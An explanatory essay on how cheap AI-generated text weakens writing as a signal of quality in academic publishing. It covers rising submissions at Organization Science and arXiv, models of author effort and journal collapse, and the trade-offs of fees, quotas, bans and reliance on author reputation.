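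Hiring offers the closest measured parallel to what journals may lose. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models became common, a proposal tailored one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals, because they took more effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job.

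After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and the proposals no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones took less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market as it was before language models and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Journals differ from this market in important ways, since authors don't compete on price and referees read the whole paper, whereas an employer can't see the finished program before hiring.

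The effects on one journal are visible in its own records. *Organization Science*, which publishes research on management, received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, used a commercial detector to score the abstracts for AI writing, and found that text with some AI involvement accounted for the whole increase. They then compared the scores with what editors decided about papers submitted after the release of ChatGPT:

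| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers scoring above 70% made up 10% of submissions and 3% of the invitations to revise. Editors probably didn't know which papers these were, so they seem to have judged them weaker on other grounds. In Tiokhin's model, this looks more like writing becoming easier than like it becoming more convincing. Editors could still recognise most of the weak papers, but they had many more to read.

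When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Authors who relied heavily on AI may have had weaker papers to begin with, so the table doesn't show that using AI makes a paper worse. The AI-written abstracts were also harder to read than the others, and referees may find prose from later models more persuasive.

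Some other evidence suggests that weak papers have become harder to spot. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel discussion among journal editors, one editor said that papers were harder to reject at first reading because conscientious authors were using AI to improve their presentation. Another editor, however, had seen more incoherent papers and was rejecting them faster. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study of 18,787 submissions in which acceptance had become a poorer predictor of later citations.

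The growth in submissions extends beyond one journal. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the publisher Springer Nature received 3.1 million submissions in 2025, over 30% more than the year before.

### What authors work on when polish is cheap

Three recent theoretical papers examine how text that is easy to produce changes the way researchers work and submit papers. Their results follow from simplified assumptions, and most of these results have not yet been tested.

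Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, compare a journal with a platform that runs automated checks on papers but has nobody judge their importance. Authors divide their effort between research and presentation, and time spent on one leaves less for the other. The journal rewards research, but its reviewers may also reward presentation. In the simplest version of the model, the journal gets more research out of authors than the platform does if

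reward for presentation ÷ reward for research < cost of presentation ÷ competition between the two

where the rewards are those the journal adds, and "competition" measures how much effort on presentation raises the cost of doing research.

For example, suppose that research effort x and presentation effort y together cost an author x²/2 + 0.2xy + ky²/2, where k is the cost of polish. Readers already reward each unit of research with 1 and each unit of presentation with 0.3. A journal adds 0.2 to the reward for research. If its reviewers are impressed by polish, it also adds 0.1 to the reward for presentation, which is half as much. Authors then choose these amounts of research:

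| Cost of polish (k) | Automated checks only | Journal that rewards polish | Journal that ignores polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Reviewers who are impressed by polish do little harm when it is hard to produce, because authors can't easily add more of it. Once polish is easy to produce, these reviewers lead authors to do less research than they would with no journal at all, because the limit in the formula falls from 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 to 0.08 ÷ 0.2 = 0.4, which is below the journal's ratio of 0.5. If reviewers ignored polish, research effort would rise by only 0.06 in the first row, but by 0.50 in the second.

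Reviewers may not learn to ignore polish on their own. Able researchers tend to both do good research and present it well, so a polished paper may still be slightly more likely to be good, and a reviewer who wants to pick the best papers has reason to give polish some credit. A journal that commits to ignoring polish therefore selects papers a little less accurately but gives authors better incentives. Bichler and Gopal suggest review forms on which reviewers assess the contribution and its evidence before giving an overall verdict.

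They acknowledge a limit to the argument. If AI makes polishing text take no time, authors no longer have to neglect their research to do it. The example also leaves out that clear writing helps readers.

AI that makes text easier to produce could also lead researchers to develop their papers less thoroughly, even if it never makes a mistake. In *The unintended consequences of large language models*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) model a researcher who looks for a promising project, decides whether to develop it, and then decides when to stop improving it and start another. The researcher becomes choosier about what to publish when AI speeds up the search, because looking for something better takes less time, and less choosy when AI speeds up the routine work of writing up. In both cases, the researcher stops improving each paper sooner.

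Suppose a researcher has a publishable paper. A first week of extra checks would add 12 units of value, a second 9 and a third 6. If a week on new projects is worth 8, the researcher does two weeks of checks. If AI makes new projects quicker, so that a week on them is worth 10, the researcher stops after one. But if AI also halves the time the checks take, the third week's checks take only half a week, which would be worth 5 on new projects, so the researcher does all three. The effect of AI on thoroughness therefore depends on which part of the work it speeds up. Duede and colleagues doubt that saving time on chores will give scientists more time to think.

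### How a journal's acceptance can lose its value

Publication in a journal is valuable to an author partly because other good authors publish there. In Bichler and Gopal's model, readers value a journal's acceptance according to the share of accepted papers that are genuine contributions. If the journal accepts some weak submissions, that share falls, and good authors may withdraw in growing numbers, as the owners of good cars did in Akerlof's used-car market.

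In Bichler and Gopal's numerical example, a journal with a junk load of 0.1 on their scale receives 0.97 of genuine work. It would recover from almost any temporary loss of good authors, since it collapses only if genuine submissions fall below about 0.01. With a junk load of 0.4, it receives 0.73 and collapses below about 0.07. Once the junk load passes about 0.68, genuine submissions drop from 0.29 to nothing. Removing some of the junk afterwards may not bring good authors back, because none of them wants to be the first to return.

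This example pessimistically assumes that reviewers accept junk as often as genuine work. At *Organization Science*, editors invited revisions of papers with the highest AI scores about a quarter as often as those with the lowest, and some of the high-scoring papers were presumably good. A journal that never accepted junk would suffer delays but not this kind of collapse. An editor worried about collapse should track how many papers arrive, how much junk the journal accepts, and whether good authors are still submitting.

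### Who pays for each remedy

Journals and archives have several ways to make submissions informative again, and each puts most of the burden on different people:

| Remedy | Who bears most of the burden | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A fee for each submission | Authors with little money | Weak papers from rich laboratories |
| A quota for each author | Authors with many good papers | Weak papers from authors with nothing better |
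| A ban for unchecked AI text | Careless authors and the staff who investigate them | Weak papers that somebody has proofread |
| Reviewing that ignores presentation | Referees | Weak papers whose faults are hard to find |
| Required data and code | Authors without technical help | Sound but trivial work |

A submission fee is the most direct replacement for the lost cost of writing. If writing now costs 0.3 in Tiokhin's model, a fee between 0.5 and 3.7 brings the total to between 0.8 and 4, the range that separates good papers from weak ones. But the same fee burdens some authors more than others. With a fee of 2.5, a laboratory that feels the fee only a tenth as much as the model assumes bears a total cost of 0.55 and keeps sending weak papers, while one that feels it twice as much bears 5.3 and stops sending even good ones.

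A quota makes authors choose among their own papers. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, calculates the average value of what an author submits if the values of the author's manuscripts are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. With M manuscripts and a quota of K, it is

1 − (K + 1) ÷ (2(M + 1))

If an author has ten manuscripts and a quota allows only two submissions, the best two are worth 0.86 on average, compared with 0.5 for all ten. If AI lets the author draft twenty, the average for the best two rises to 0.93. Under a quota, easier drafting can therefore improve what a journal receives, if authors know which of their papers are best.

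Authors seem to be better at ranking their own papers than at judging how good each one is. Lawford cites a survey at a computer science conference in which authors' median estimate of their chance of acceptance was 70%, when the true rate was about 25%. At another conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the referees' scores did. A fee discourages only authors who know that a paper is probably not good enough, but a quota can work even if authors only know which of their papers are better than others.

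One advantage of a fee over a quota is that an author with four excellent papers can submit all four. Suppose every author has eight manuscripts and a journal can review two per author. If the fee burdens all authors equally, the reviewed papers are worth 0.88 on average under a fee and 0.83 under a quota. But suppose the fee burdens half the authors twice as much as the rest. At the fee that keeps total submissions the same, the less burdened authors submit four papers each and the others are priced out. The average then falls to 0.75.

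Several journals introduced submission limits or fees in 2026. Lawford reports that *The Accounting Review* limits each author to eight new submissions in 24 months, and that *California Management Review* began charging a fee in September after finding that its existing limits weren't enough.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap and explained that monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv received about 42,000 submissions in October, the first month under the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate barely changed between the two months.

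The limit may have prevented a larger rise, but 24 papers a year is more than most researchers write, and co-authors can take turns submitting. A quota also doesn't stop submissions from rising as the number of authors grows. In 2027, a public administration journal on Lawford's list will close the co-author loophole by counting each paper toward every author's limit of three a year. That rule could make researchers reluctant to join a colleague's project.

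Penalties burden careful authors much less. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for anyone who submits a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors hadn't checked what a language model wrote. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) gives examples, including references to papers that don't exist and a leftover note to fill in a table with real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, argued that readers can't trust anything in such a paper. After the ban, authors may have to get papers accepted by a reputable journal or conference before arXiv will take them. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv typically lifts this requirement after three such papers.

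The ban can change what authors do even if few are caught. If checking the references takes half a day and a banned author would lose the equivalent of 60 days, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a ban exceeds one in 120. But arXiv may find even that rate hard to achieve. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, pointed out to Times Higher Education that arXiv can expect thousands of papers with invented references every year, and that staff must judge each case and answer appeals.

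An invented reference is good evidence of carelessness, but a paper without one may still be careless or trivial. Invented references will also become rarer as models make fewer such mistakes and authors learn to run a quick check for them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that tools for detecting unchecked text have a "short useful lifetime" because AI changes and users react to arXiv's measures.

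Asking authors to declare their use of AI takes less effort for everyone but seems to achieve little, since authors can easily omit the declaration. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title after examining 5.2 million papers and the policies of 5,114 journals.

An archive can also have others screen its submissions. The Decoder reports that arXiv's computer science section now requires review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first. This helps arXiv's volunteer moderators but sends more papers to journals, which are already short of referees.

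Reviewing that ignores presentation places no new burden on authors but requires more of referees, who may find it difficult to work out what a paper contributes without using its fluency as a shortcut. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists rated working papers more highly after a language editor had improved them. Some of the edits may have made the arguments easier to follow, so a journal can't simply tell referees to disregard everything a good editor does.

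### Real data with little to say

Requiring data and code is the best protection against invented results, since a consistent dataset is harder to fabricate than a paragraph. The requirement is less useful against an AI system that runs real experiments. Bichler and Gopal describe a twelve-week trial in which 936 AI agents, deployed by 35 laboratories, produced 936 studies with code and data. In blind comparisons, the agents' studies scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour and on how well the measurements supported the claims, but lower on novelty and significance.

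A similar trial of refereeing suggests that referees are poor at finding mistakes when they read only the text. They flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected versions. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and an editor would have learned almost nothing from it. Checks that use the data and code should do better, but they don't screen out sound work that hardly matters.

Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, of which 20 are important, 30 are flawed and 50 are sound but trivial. An automated check that removes every flawed paper raises the share of important ones from 20% to 29%. If easier text generation then triples the number of trivial papers, the share falls to 12%, even though the check still removes every flawed paper. The journal now needs help judging importance, which experts may agree on less than soundness. In one pilot that scored papers separately for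 quality and impact, reviewers' scores were more consistent for quality.

Refusing papers written by AI wouldn't fix this, because AI systems have also solved important problems, and people wrote plenty of trivial papers before AI could help them.

### Falling back on famous names

An editor who can't judge every paper's importance may use the author's reputation instead. Suppose one submission in ten is worth reviewing, good writing has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a well-known author's name has a ratio of 3. The journal has enough referees to review any paper with more than a 15% chance of being worthwhile:

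| | When good writing is informative | When anyone can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-written paper by a well-known author | 40% | 25% |
| Well-written paper by an unknown author | 18% | 10% |

The unknown author used to get a review and now doesn't, because they have lost a way to stand out. The editor still gives authors' names the same weight as before.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may come to rely more on pedigree and affiliation, which would undo some of the help AI has given people who write in a second language. One of the editors in *Generative AI in Publishing* also feared that overwhelmed colleagues would favor authors they already knew. The danger is greater if editors overrate names, and they may, since referees rejected the same finance paper almost three times as often under a novice's name as under a Nobel laureate's. Rules like arXiv's, which requires new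 authors to find an established one to endorse them, give a further advantage to people with connections.

Reputation may also be a poor substitute for the lost information. Galdin and Silbert estimated that on Freelancer.com, everything employers could see about a worker apart from the proposal and price, including past ratings, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Academic records are probably more informative, but they don't help in judging someone's first paper.

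Editors can give unknown authors other ways to be noticed. Working code or a machine-checked proof is equally good evidence whether it comes from a student or a professor, and an editor can look for it before deciding which papers to send to referees. A journal could also send referees a small random sample of the papers by unknown authors that it would otherwise reject at first reading. If the referees recommend many of them, the journal's editors are relying too much on names.
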